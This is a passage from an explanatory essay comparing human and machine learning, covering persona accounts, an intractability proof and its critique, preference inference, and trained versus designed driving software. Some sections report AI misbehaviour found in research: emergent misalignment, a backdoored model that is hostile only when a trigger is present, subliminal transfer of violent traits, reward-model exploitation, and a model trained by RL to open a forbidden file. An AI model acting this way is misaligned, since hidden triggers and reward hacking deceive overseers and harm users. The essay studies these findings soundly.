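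An inductive bias probe gives a trained model a little information about a new task and tests how the model fills in the rest. Suppose the force on a planet is 1 at distance 1 and ¼ at distance 2. A model that had learned Newton's law would predict 1/9 at distance 3. One that drew a straight line through the two points would predict −½, meaning that the sun pushes the planet away.

The model predicted orbits very accurately, but it did not extrapolate as Newton's law requires. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions, they got a nonsensical one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with a model the size of GPT-2 and up to 20 billion tokens of training data, and treats the cause as an open question.

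This model was trained only on orbits, so the result doesn't show that a language model, whose training data describes Newton's law many times, would fail in the same way. A model might also represent forces in a form that adapting it to the new task doesn't reveal. Even then, the failure matters in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on such probes also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depend on the same underlying rules. A model that predicts people's choices accurately could similarly lack any representation of their reasons, and predict wrongly once those reasons lead to different choices.

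### How people and trained systems learn

The difference in process between people and AI systems may start with how they learn. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) compare AI systems with children in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. A toddler may handle a new toy at random, watch another child or follow an adult's instructions, and switches freely between these. AI systems, they argue, learn in separate stages that engineers design, and learn "essentially *nothing*" once in use. Some of these criticisms apply to current systems better than others.

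Large language models learn from far more words than people do. Developers train the largest models on more than 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 7.5 trillion words. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear about 790 million words by age 20, less than 1/9,000 as many. But counting words leaves out everything a child sees and touches. People also don't start from a random network, as Dupoux and colleagues stress, because evolution has already shaped the brain. Still, evolution can't have stored anything like a training set in the brain. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, according to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

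The claim that these systems do not learn in use is right if "learning" means changing the parameters, which normally stay fixed after release. It is too strong as a description of behaviour, because a language model can apply a rule it first encountered earlier in the same conversation, and many assistants save notes to read in later ones. Still, reading a note about yesterday's mistake differs from practising until the mistake goes away. Developers also retrain models on new data, but Dupoux and colleagues count that as learning done by engineers on the model's behalf.

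Their criticism is weakest on learning by action. They describe language model training as prediction followed by RLHF, and leave out RL on checkable tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaGo Zero clearly learned by acting, although they needed far more practice than people do. A person who played five games of Go a day for 50 years would play about 91,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days.

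A child also chooses more of what it practises than an AI system does. Developers usually choose the system's tasks, their order and the scoring, though self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically and models now write and grade some training material. Dupoux and colleagues want a controller inside the system to make these choices, using signals such as uncertainty and prediction error. They call their design a conceptual sketch, so it is not yet known whether such a system would learn more like a child.

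### Where the resemblance goes deeper

Human and machine learning may still share a basic mechanism. In the slot machine games, the Rescorla–Wagner model represented a simple learner. Its rule is

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the expected reward, r is the reward received and α sets the size of the step. Gradient descent on the squared error ½(r − V)² gives exactly this rule. Rothschild quotes Robert Rescorla, who helped devise the model to explain conditioning in animals, noting how close it is to the rule used in neural networks. There is also evidence from the brain. The activity of dopamine neurons in mammals tracks the gap between expected and received reward, much as temporal-difference learning does.

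Rothschild asks what AI would teach us about human learning if it proved to be a good model of it, but leaves open whether future evidence will show that it is. He accepts that the algorithms used to train networks have no known counterpart in the brain, and that people may have inborn biases for learning about numbers, space or other agents. But he thinks AI has overturned the old argument that gradual error correction is too weak to produce structured thought. This makes error correction a possible explanation of human learning, but doesn't show that it is the right one.

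People cannot access most of what their brains do, such as adjusting posture. Global workspace theory holds that a small part of the brain's activity becomes widely available within the brain, so that the person can report it and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that trained language models have developed something that works similarly.

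Researchers look for a global workspace in language models with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If strengthening a pattern of internal activity makes "rabbit" more likely in the model's later output, averaged over many contexts, the researchers treat that pattern as representing "rabbit" in a form the model is ready to put into words. They call the set of these patterns the J-space. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the J-space has all five properties they looked for.

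The model's ability to report these patterns should count for less than the other properties, because the lens selects patterns by their effect on what the model will say. If the model also relies on them for deliberate reasoning and can use them flexibly, as the paper claims, that would be stronger evidence. Anthropic studied its own models and invited outside experts to comment. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the theory and so are well placed to judge the work, but they say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. Even a similar function wouldn't establish that a model has experiences.

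If the finding holds, it might help explain the addition result. The model could be unable to report on the two paths and so produce the explanation people usually give, though nobody has shown this yet.

### Why the result acts like a person

A chat assistant writes as "I" and keeps a recognisable manner, although pretraining only taught it to continue text by millions of different writers. There are three proposed explanations for this.

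In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe the model as playing whatever character suits the conversation. Their example is twenty questions. A person thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a model can answer without having settled on one. If the user gives up and generates the final reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, always consistent with its earlier answers. The couplets show that models can sometimes prepare a word in advance, but several candidates were active at once in that case too.

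Anthropic's researchers put more weight on post-training. In their account, pretraining produces a model that can play many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Persona Vectors* (2025) found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and strengthening a direction brought out the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared a model's activity while it played many different characters. The activity varied mainly along one direction, which corresponded to how much the character resembled an assistant. A similar direction already existed in base models.

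Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the machinery behind the character is nothing like a person. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar as an individual. She doesn't get drunk herself. If she did, she would confuse one drunk with another and predict them less well, so training would push her towards staying sober. People can predict an angry friend by feeling a little angry themselves, but only because human brains are alike. A language model doesn't start out similar to a human brain, so they see no reason for it to predict people this way.

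| Account | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Playing a character | The character changes easily with the conversation, and the model commits to no more than the text requires |
| Selecting a character | One character persists, and training a narrow habit also changes other traits that go with it |
| A predictor unlike people | The internal processes differ from those of the people imitated, and human-like behaviour may fail where training didn't enforce it |

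All three accounts could be partly right. GPT-4.5 passed as human twice as often when Jones and Bergen gave it a persona. This fits the role-play account and shows that the model could still play more than one character after post-training.

The best evidence for selection comes from experiments in which narrow training has wide effects. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained on text about a fictional study of biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem. Its developers then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it began exploiting the others as well. One feature representing the biases was active in all 100 short chats tested, but in only one of the same 100 prompts without the chat format. Suppressing this feature and others related to the biases cut the chance of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. Lindsey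 and colleagues conclude that the biases had become part of the assistant's character. A simpler rule, such as "in a chat, do what reward models rate highly", would also explain most of this.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that is harder to explain by a simple rule. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples in which it supplied insecure code without telling the user the code was insecure, it gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The difference lay in what the answers implied about whoever wrote them, as the selection account would predict.

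The addition paths and Maia-2 are good evidence for what Yudkowsky and Soares say about the machinery. Maia-2 played a novice's blunder while its internal state contained the information needed for the best move. Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude that a model trained on kind words would only be performing if it expressed kindness. That conclusion needs a further argument, because an unfamiliar process can still get the right result, as Haiku does when it adds correctly by a method not taught in school. A system could in principle also pursue human aims by means no human uses.

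Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, expects training on human text to make AI systems more like people. The workspace finding is some evidence that AI systems and people process information in similar ways, but it is little evidence about whether their aims are similar. Yudkowsky and Soares support their broader claim by pointing to a difference between gradient descent and evolution. They argue that evolution had to work through a small genome, so making people actually friendly was a simple way to make them seem friendly. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so such shortcuts are less necessary. They admit that biologists don't yet fully understand how human friendship evolved, which makes it hard to judge how much this difference matters.

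Training on a score makes the accounts harder to tell apart, because it can reinforce behaviour that wouldn't fit any helpful character. In Goodfire's experiment, ordinary RL taught a model to open a forbidden file. RL may have selected a character who cheats, or it may have built a habit that bypasses the character. The model trained to exploit reward models is a precedent for a bypass, because its habit of adding chocolate to recipes depended mostly on paths that didn't involve the bias features. Testing whether Goodfire's model had also become less honest in ordinary conversation would help show which had happened.

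## Whether behaviour is enough to recover human cognition

Lindsey and colleagues could find out how Haiku adds because they could change its internal activity and watch the answer change. A system trained on records of people cannot do this to them and can learn only from what they did. A developer may want the system to copy that behaviour, while a psychologist may want to learn its causes, such as a person's goals or the steps in her thinking. The claim that learning human-like behaviour is computationally intractable is an objection to the developer's goal. The arguments from the dieter and from Block's machine, both described below, are meant to show that even a perfect copy would not reveal the causes.

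### A proof that copying is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that the mind is a form of computation, so that some program behaves as people do. They claim to prove that nobody could find such a program from data in a practical amount of time.

Their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, has better conditions than any real one. The data contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation s, written as n binary digits, with a behaviour. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows:

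- Given: a way of drawing examples from the distribution D of human behaviour, and a limit K on the length of a program.
- Task: find a program A, no longer than K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is how often the program does something a person might do. The fraction is how often it would do so if it chose at random. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

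Suppose there are 16 possible behaviours and a person might show 4 of them. Random choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², the program has to succeed 25.01 per cent of the time, and if δ(n) is 1/n, the method is allowed to fail to find such a program in 99 attempts out of 100. The theorem therefore rules out much more than a perfect copy.

A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, n. At n = 100, a method that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰.

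The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, whose intractability follows from a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara. Here each example is a string x of n binary digits with a label y, which is 0 or 1. The solver can draw as many examples as it has time for, and knows that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of that length, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000 and γ = 0.5, the advantage over guessing is at most 1/2¹⁰⁰.

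The solver has to tell perfection from guesswork, which can be hard because the perfect program may be hidden among an astronomical number of useless ones.

Now suppose that someone had a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run M many times, which produces many candidate programs.
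3. Test every candidate on fresh examples and keep the best.
4. Answer "perfect" if the best candidate clearly does better than a half, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, M must find a better-than-chance program at least occasionally. With a success rate of 1 in 100, the probability that 500 runs all fail is under 1 per cent. If no good program exists, all the candidates score about a half. Each step is fast, so the procedure would quickly solve an intractable problem. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M can't exist, and call this the Ingenia theorem.

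They infer from the theorem that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but differs from people in exponentially many situations. They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a tractable way to make and join the pieces would be a tractable way to make the whole.

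They also expect rigorous tests to expose these systems. Centaur's odd behaviour when it acted alone fits that expectation, but it is weak evidence for the theorem, because a model trained on a limited range of experiments could fail outside that range even if the theorem were false.

### What the proof assumes about people

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the meaning of D changes partway through the proof. D is first the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The learning method M might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on examples from such a distribution. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

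The appendix to the original paper does require M to work for every distribution. That makes the reduction valid, but it changes the theorem into one that rules out a method for learning every efficiently generated pattern. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these patterns can't be learned. One example is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which engineers design so that nobody can work back from the output to the input.

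Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same proof can be applied to other subjects. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof then implies that learning to classify them is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it over a decade ago. A defender could object that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as n grows. Guerzhoy avoids this objection with a simpler example, in which the proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This is easy for pictures of any size.

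The proof by van Rooij and colleagues that learning from human behaviour is intractable wrongly treats the worst case as the actual case. Computer scientists believe no fast method can decide, for every set of logical conditions, whether all the conditions can be true together. Yet a fast method exists when each condition mentions only two variables, so a proof that a particular set is hard has to draw on the properties of that set. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, since chess players follow the rules of chess and writers mostly follow grammar. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would need to define that structure mathematically and show that learning remains intractable despite it.

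They might argue that human behaviour contains the unlearnable patterns because people can carry out almost any procedure, including computing a hash with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that if the record includes the written steps, the procedure may be much easier to learn. If the record leaves out something essential, such as a secret key, prediction is impossible for an uninteresting reason, since another person without the key couldn't predict the result either. The procedures people follow may also resemble ones that exist as computer code, which a model can learn from directly.

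Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that can be sampled efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that these still include countless distributions that no human would produce. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that carried the original proof, published the objection in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest have not softened their view of AI in psychology. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* announces a later article in which they warn that research based on AI models can never substitute for understanding human thought. That warning may be right for other reasons, but it doesn't answer Guerzhoy's objection.

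Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event occurred or P = NP, which would mean that many problems thought to be intractable are not. This argument is less convincing than the objection to the proof, because evolution didn't have to match an existing distribution of behaviour, as Dr Ingenia does.

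Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. How far copying can go is still an experimental question, and the chess and psychology results are better evidence on it than the theorem.

### The dieter who eats cake

Even if an AI copies a person's behaviour perfectly, it may still be impossible to tell what she wants. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann explain a person's behaviour in two parts. A reward function R gives the value she places on each outcome, and a planner p is the process, good or bad, by which she turns those values into actions. Together they produce her policy, π = p(R), but an observer sees only π.

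Take a woman who says she is on a diet and eats cake 80 per cent of the times she is offered it. Set the value of refusing at 0 and write v for the value she places on eating the cake. With the function σ that turned differences in reward into probabilities in RLHF, all of these accounts fit:

| Account | Value of cake (v) | Probability of eating it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves cake and acts on it | +1.39 | σ(v) | 80% |
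| She would rather not, but the sight of cake tempts her | −1.61 | σ(v + 3) | 80% |
| She reliably does the opposite of what she wants | −1.39 | σ(−v) | 80% |

More observations of the same kind can't help, because the accounts give the same prediction for every one. A different kind of observation doesn't settle the question either, because the other accounts can be adjusted to fit it. When she orders lunch a day ahead, with no cake in sight, she chooses cake only 17 per cent of the time. The account with temptation predicts this, since σ(−1.61) is 0.17. But the first account also fits if she values cake at +1.39 on the spot and at −1.61 a day ahead, and the contrary account fits if the signs of those two values are reversed. In general, for any reward function an observer proposes, some planner produces the observed behaviour, even if it has to be a planner that ignores the reward.

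When two theories fit equally well, scientists normally prefer the simpler one. Simplicity doesn't obviously favour the temptation theory here, because it needs two numbers (−1.61 and 3) and so does the theory that the person loves cake.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove something more general, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes a thing. Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy. So no pair of planner and reward can be shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself, except by a fixed amount. Some absurd pairs come within a fixed amount of this minimum:

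- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always picks the worst option, with that reward reversed
- a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless, with a reward of zero for everything.

The intended account can't be much simpler than these, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove it, that it is probably more complex. It has to separate the dieter's mistakes from her wishes, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information. The fixed amounts also depend on the programming language. A language with human wants and weaknesses built in might make the intended account the shortest, but whoever chose that language would have supplied the missing assumption.

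An assumption about how behaviour relates to what people want can settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. An observer could assume that people usually choose what they value more, which rules out the contrary dieter. They could assume that regret is a sign of a mistake, so that "I wish I hadn't" is evidence that eating the cake was one, or that choices made in advance are better evidence of what someone wants than choices made in front of the dessert trolley. People often make such assumptions about each other, and do fairly well because they are alike. The assumptions may be true, but the record of behaviour can't confirm them, since someone who always says the opposite of what she feels would express the same regret.

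RLHF makes one of these assumptions. Its formula for raters' choices assumes that raters value what they choose, as the first account assumes of the dieter. If a rater picks a flattering answer in a weak moment but would rather have heard the truth, the reward model is still trained as if she valued flattery.

A behavioural clone of the dieter avoids the problem as long as she stays in familiar situations, because it only has to eat cake 80 per cent of the time. The problem arises for a system meant to help her, which must either order the cake or hide it. It can also arise when the situation changes. If a model was trained only on meals with cake in view and had learned the first account, it would predict that she orders cake in advance 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 17. A wrong account of the cause can be harmless until conditions change, as with the car that braked for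 its own brake light.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to ask whether behaviour could show that a system is intelligent. Programmers list everything an interrogator could type first in a conversation of fixed length and write one sensible reply to each. They then do the same for everything the interrogator could type next, and continue until the end of the conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far in the resulting table and prints the stored reply.

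Block's argument has two premises. The first is that the machine would respond sensibly to anything the interrogator might type, so its success isn't luck. The second is that it only looks up answers, so any intelligence in them belongs to the programmers. Block thought the machine itself had about as much intelligence as a toaster. If both premises are right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

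The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. Suppose an interrogator types five messages of 20 words each, and about 10 words could sensibly come next at each point. There are then 10²⁰ possible messages and 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of five messages, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block accepted that the machine was impractical. He was attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The objection that the table would be too large works better against the claim that conversation is no evidence of intelligence. A real system that talks sensibly in far more situations than it has room to store must be using some pattern in them. This rules out the table, but it doesn't identify the process the system uses instead. Haiku, for example, adds two-digit numbers correctly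 without a table of all 10,000 sums and without the method taught in school.

The size argument is also much weaker for narrow tests, because a table of 10,000 sums would fit on any phone. Even the psychology data are small enough to store. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) compares Centaur's 70 billion parameters, each of 16 bits, with the 10 million human choices it learned from, which carry at most about 5 bits each. On those figures, the model could store the choices about 22,000 times over. (The paper gives a ratio of 14 million, which doesn't follow from its numbers.) Size therefore can't show that Centaur did more than memorise. The evidence that it did comes from its predictions for people and experiments outside its training data.

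### Whether a good prediction explains anything

There are many ways to build a working copy of human behaviour, so it is uncertain how much psychologists would learn from one. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of sorting a list, where bubble sort, insertion sort and many other methods all produce the same result. They conclude that behaviour can't show which process produced it, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the Ingenia theorem.

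Whether behaviour is enough to recover human cognition depends on what counts as behaviour. Given a list of ten items already in order, insertion sort and the basic version of bubble sort produce the same output, but the first makes 9 comparisons and the second makes 45. Someone could distinguish them by timing them if each comparison took about the same time. Psychologists use response times and patterns of error in the same way, which can rule out many possible explanations of how people think without ever leaving only one.

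Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur isn't a candidate theory of cognition, because such a theory has to propose mechanisms in psychological terms, such as how a memory is stored and how it fades. Centaur proposes none, so they call it a model of behaviour without cognition. They contrast it with Soar and ACT-R, long-running projects that build general models of the mind from explicit parts. These theories all rule out some results, such as memories of events becoming easier to recall over time, or people recalling longer lists of words better than shorter ones. If people did behave like that, researchers could train a model like Centaur on records of the behaviour and it would predict it just as readily.

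They then argue that poor predictions from Centaur would not refute any psychological idea, because the fault might lie in the data, the training method, the network design or any of the 70 billion parameters. They conclude that Centaur "isn't even wrong". This criticism is fair to the training method as a theory of the mind, but less fair to the finished model, which makes definite predictions and has been wrong about people, for instance when it repeated 256 digits.

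Orr and colleagues also doubt that Centaur simulates a task by predicting a transcript of it. In one experiment, people saw a coloured stimulus and had to press a button quickly or hold back. Centaur reads a transcript with lines such as "You see colour2 and press <<X>> in 381.0ms" and predicts the missing text. The milliseconds are part of the text and don't measure any process in the model. Orr and colleagues propose, half seriously, giving people the same transcripts, with about 135,000 trials to read before the test. Nobody knows whether people would use the same mental processes on that version as on the original.

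Defenders of predictive models reply that prediction can help researchers find an explanation even if it doesn't provide one. Suppose a theory correctly predicts 70 of a person's 100 choices. The 30 misses could be random, in which case the theory is as good as it can be, or they could follow a pattern the theory lacks. If a trained model correctly predicts 85 of the same choices, they include at least 15 that the theory missed, and a researcher can read through those for the pattern.

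Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way in their 2025 *Nature* paper, on a task in which people chose between two products after seeing experts' ratings. The starting theory was that people choose the product with more favourable ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. In some of the choices that Centaur predicted and the theory missed, people followed the reliable expert against the majority. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies. The new theory predicted choices about as well as Centaur, in a form that people could understand.

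This seems a good answer to the charge that Centaur is useless to theorists, but anyone who gives it accepts most of what Orr and colleagues say about explanation, because the readable theory explains the behaviour and Centaur shows researchers where to look. Orr and colleagues credit Centaur with contributing to automated science and with bringing the data from 160 experiments into one format. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether better prediction will lead to a unified theory of the mind, and one revised theory of product choice is slight evidence that it will.

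Van Rooij and colleagues deny that building a mind would be enough to explain it, but they accept simulations as tests of whether a proposed mechanism could work. Finding the mechanism that people actually use may be harder than finding one that works. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes Patricia Rich and colleagues' companion to the Ingenia theorem, in which a psychologist called Dr Conjectura must find an explanation of limited length that is consistent with her observations and background assumptions. Rich and colleagues prove that this task is intractable too. If their proof also allows arbitrary observations, psychologists can make Guerzhoy's reply, that the people they study are not a worst case.

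## What is lost when behaviour is trained instead of designed

In October 2020, Tesla gave some testers of its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), a function called "rolling stop". It let a car cross a junction with stop signs on every road without coming to a complete stop. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car did this only if:

1. the driver had enabled the function
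2. every road into the junction had a stop sign
3. the car was travelling below 5.6 miles an hour
4. it detected no relevant moving cars nearby
5. it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby
6. it had a good enough view of the junction
7. no road into the junction had a speed limit above 30 miles an hour.

Otherwise the car stopped. In January 2022, Tesla discussed the function with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, and then recalled 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes. A software update switched the function off.

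By August 2023, Tesla was testing a version of its Full Self-Driving software that had learned to drive from videos of its customers' driving. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a drive that Musk streamed live. Musk said that the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one junction the car slowed down, rolled over the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5 per cent of people stop completely. He was correcting Musk, who had said 5 per cent, according to Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*.

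The recordings are the obvious explanation, because a faithful copy of those drivers would roll through nearly every stop sign. But neither article quotes anyone saying so outright, and a car can fail to stop for other reasons. Fortune (2023) reports that in February 2023, before the learned version, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles partly because they might not stop completely at junctions. Tesla had switched off the rolling stop a year earlier.

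Trained and designed systems differ more clearly in how well people can understand and change their behaviour. Training weakens five things that designed software can offer: a stated specification, readable reasons for what it does, repairs that affect only one part, proofs about its behaviour on every input, and a traceable source for each fault.

### A specification that people can check

The seven conditions specify in advance what the car should do, so NHTSA could discuss them with Tesla without waiting for someone to get hurt.

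The choice of examples is the nearest equivalent to a designed rule for a trained policy. *Cars that learn from humans*, a chapter of Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes how workers graded video clips so that Tesla could train only on good driving. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". That standard doesn't settle whether such a driver stops fully at an empty junction.

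Somebody has to settle such details, often in instructions to the people who label the videos. Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla labellers. Quartz reports that some said managers had told them to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*, the aim was a car that drives like a human. If the workers are right, Tesla made a decision about traffic law where regulators were unlikely to see it.

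The way a system is scored can also pass human habits on to it. Isaacson writes that Musk made miles between human interventions the team's main measure. A driver who never stops fully at stop signs has little reason to intervene when the car doesn't either, so this measure may favour rolling stops even if nobody wants them.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing that asks European regulators for exemptions, says the car's driving comes from a network that imitates good human drivers. It calls this approach "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". One exemption would let the car exceed the detected speed limit to suit the surrounding traffic. In place of compliance, Tesla offers measurements of how safely the cars drive.

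Giving up a precise specification can be reasonable, because a precise specification can be a bad one. In 2009, a Google test car got stuck at a four-way stop. Its programmers had specified that it follow traffic law strictly, so it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward (The Truth About Cars, *Breaking the Law Is Safer When Everyone Else Is Breaking It*, 2015).

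Some of a trained system's behaviour can also be stated. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the notes for a version that Tesla began releasing in November. According to the notes, the car can slow down for speed cameras, but won't do so again at a camera where the driver has cancelled the slowdown twice. Anyone can read this description and ask whether a car should behave this way.

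### Reasons that people can read

If a car with the 2020 function rolled through a junction, an engineer could find out why by looking up seven values, but if a neural network were driving, the engineer could look up every value and still not know why.

Trott explains in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that developers know what they trained a language model to do, the final value of every parameter, and every operation that turns text into a prediction. They also have a general idea of what each type of component does. But they don't know how particular numbers produce a particular behaviour. Researchers have worked out part of this for a few cases, such as how Haiku adds two-digit numbers.

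Engineers can still recover partial reasons for a driving system's behaviour from its internal signals. In December 2025, NHTSA was investigating reports of Tesla's FSD running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to show how the system classified each signal and sign, whether the classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the system's map, and what the system planned to do.

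These records can show whether a car mistook a red light for green or detected red and went anyway. Electrek reports that during Musk's 2023 drive, the car tried to cross on red after detecting a green light meant for another lane. That helps explain the error, but not why the network connected the light with the wrong lane.

Such signals exist only if engineers build the system to produce them. According to Tesla's notes for the November 2026 version, a single learned visualisation has replaced the explicit signals behind the driver's display. The new display is supposed to show what the car plans to do, and it may do that well. But a model can also learn to produce a convincing picture that doesn't match the process controlling the car, much as Haiku learned to describe carrying the one.

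An engineer can trace a failure in a designed program even if the program is too long to keep in mind. Musk said version 11 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software contained more than 300,000 lines of code. Reading them once, at five seconds a line, would take about ten working weeks, and probably nobody could remember them all. But an engineer investigating a failure could start where it occurred and follow the few hundred lines that led to it.

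### Repairs that stay in one place

In 2022, Tesla removed the rolling stop by disabling one function. Musk said that Tesla had to train the learned version specifically to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. On a drive with Musk, the car still rolled past a stop sign. It later tried to run a red light, and the engineer beside Musk said that this version had "a slight regression with traffic lights".

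Nobody claimed that the stop-sign training had caused the traffic-light error, and one drive with an unreleased version of the software is weak evidence that it did. Ordinary software also has regressions, but a programmer can see which other functions use the code she is changing. Retraining, by contrast, can alter parameters that contribute to almost everything the network does.

Training a model on a narrow task can make it hostile outside that task, an effect called emergent misalignment. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected, while the original model never did. They also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain marker. This version was hostile mainly when the marker was present, so a developer who tested it without the marker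 could easily conclude that it was safe.

Removing the bad examples may not be enough either, because one model can acquire a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to it. This is called subliminal learning. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that models picked up violent tendencies this way, though the training data contained no references to violence. In the original experiments by Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), a teacher model that liked owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This generally worked only when teacher and student had started from the same base model.

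A model with two parameters shows how a student model can acquire a trait that its training examples never mention. The parameters, a and b, both start at 0. The model's preference for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 1, so the number it writes also becomes 1. The student, a fresh copy of the original model, is then trained to write 1. Gradient descent raises both of its parameters to 0.5, because both affect the number equally. The student now writes the right number and has half the teacher's preference for owls, though no example mentioned them.

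A different student might store its liking as a − b. It would learn the same number but end up with no liking, which is why the shared starting point matters. Filtering wouldn't help the first student, because nothing in the number 1 reveals the liking. This is a practical concern because developers often train new models on text from their earlier ones, although the experiments don't show how often the problem occurs in commercial training.

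Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations used in training. In 2026, OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction into a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 tests of deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and similar problems. Training on health conversations alone improved results on reward hacking, and health results improved even when the training included no health or science data.

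If the extra data had no effect and each test score were equally likely to rise or fall, 44 or more scores would improve less than once in a million tries. The evidence is weaker than this because the tests overlap, so a model that becomes more honest will improve on several at once. OpenAI also ran the tests itself. Still, so many improvements are unlikely to be due to chance.

This result is good news for developers, but it doesn't let them fix one behaviour without affecting others. A developer who trains a model on health conversations and finds that it cheats less at programming has still changed something she wasn't working on. OpenAI also found that the new traits were harder to erode with harmful fine-tuning, while the model stayed just as responsive to helpful instructions. This persistence is useful if the traits are good, but an equally persistent bad trait might be hard to remove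 with later training.

### Proof for every input

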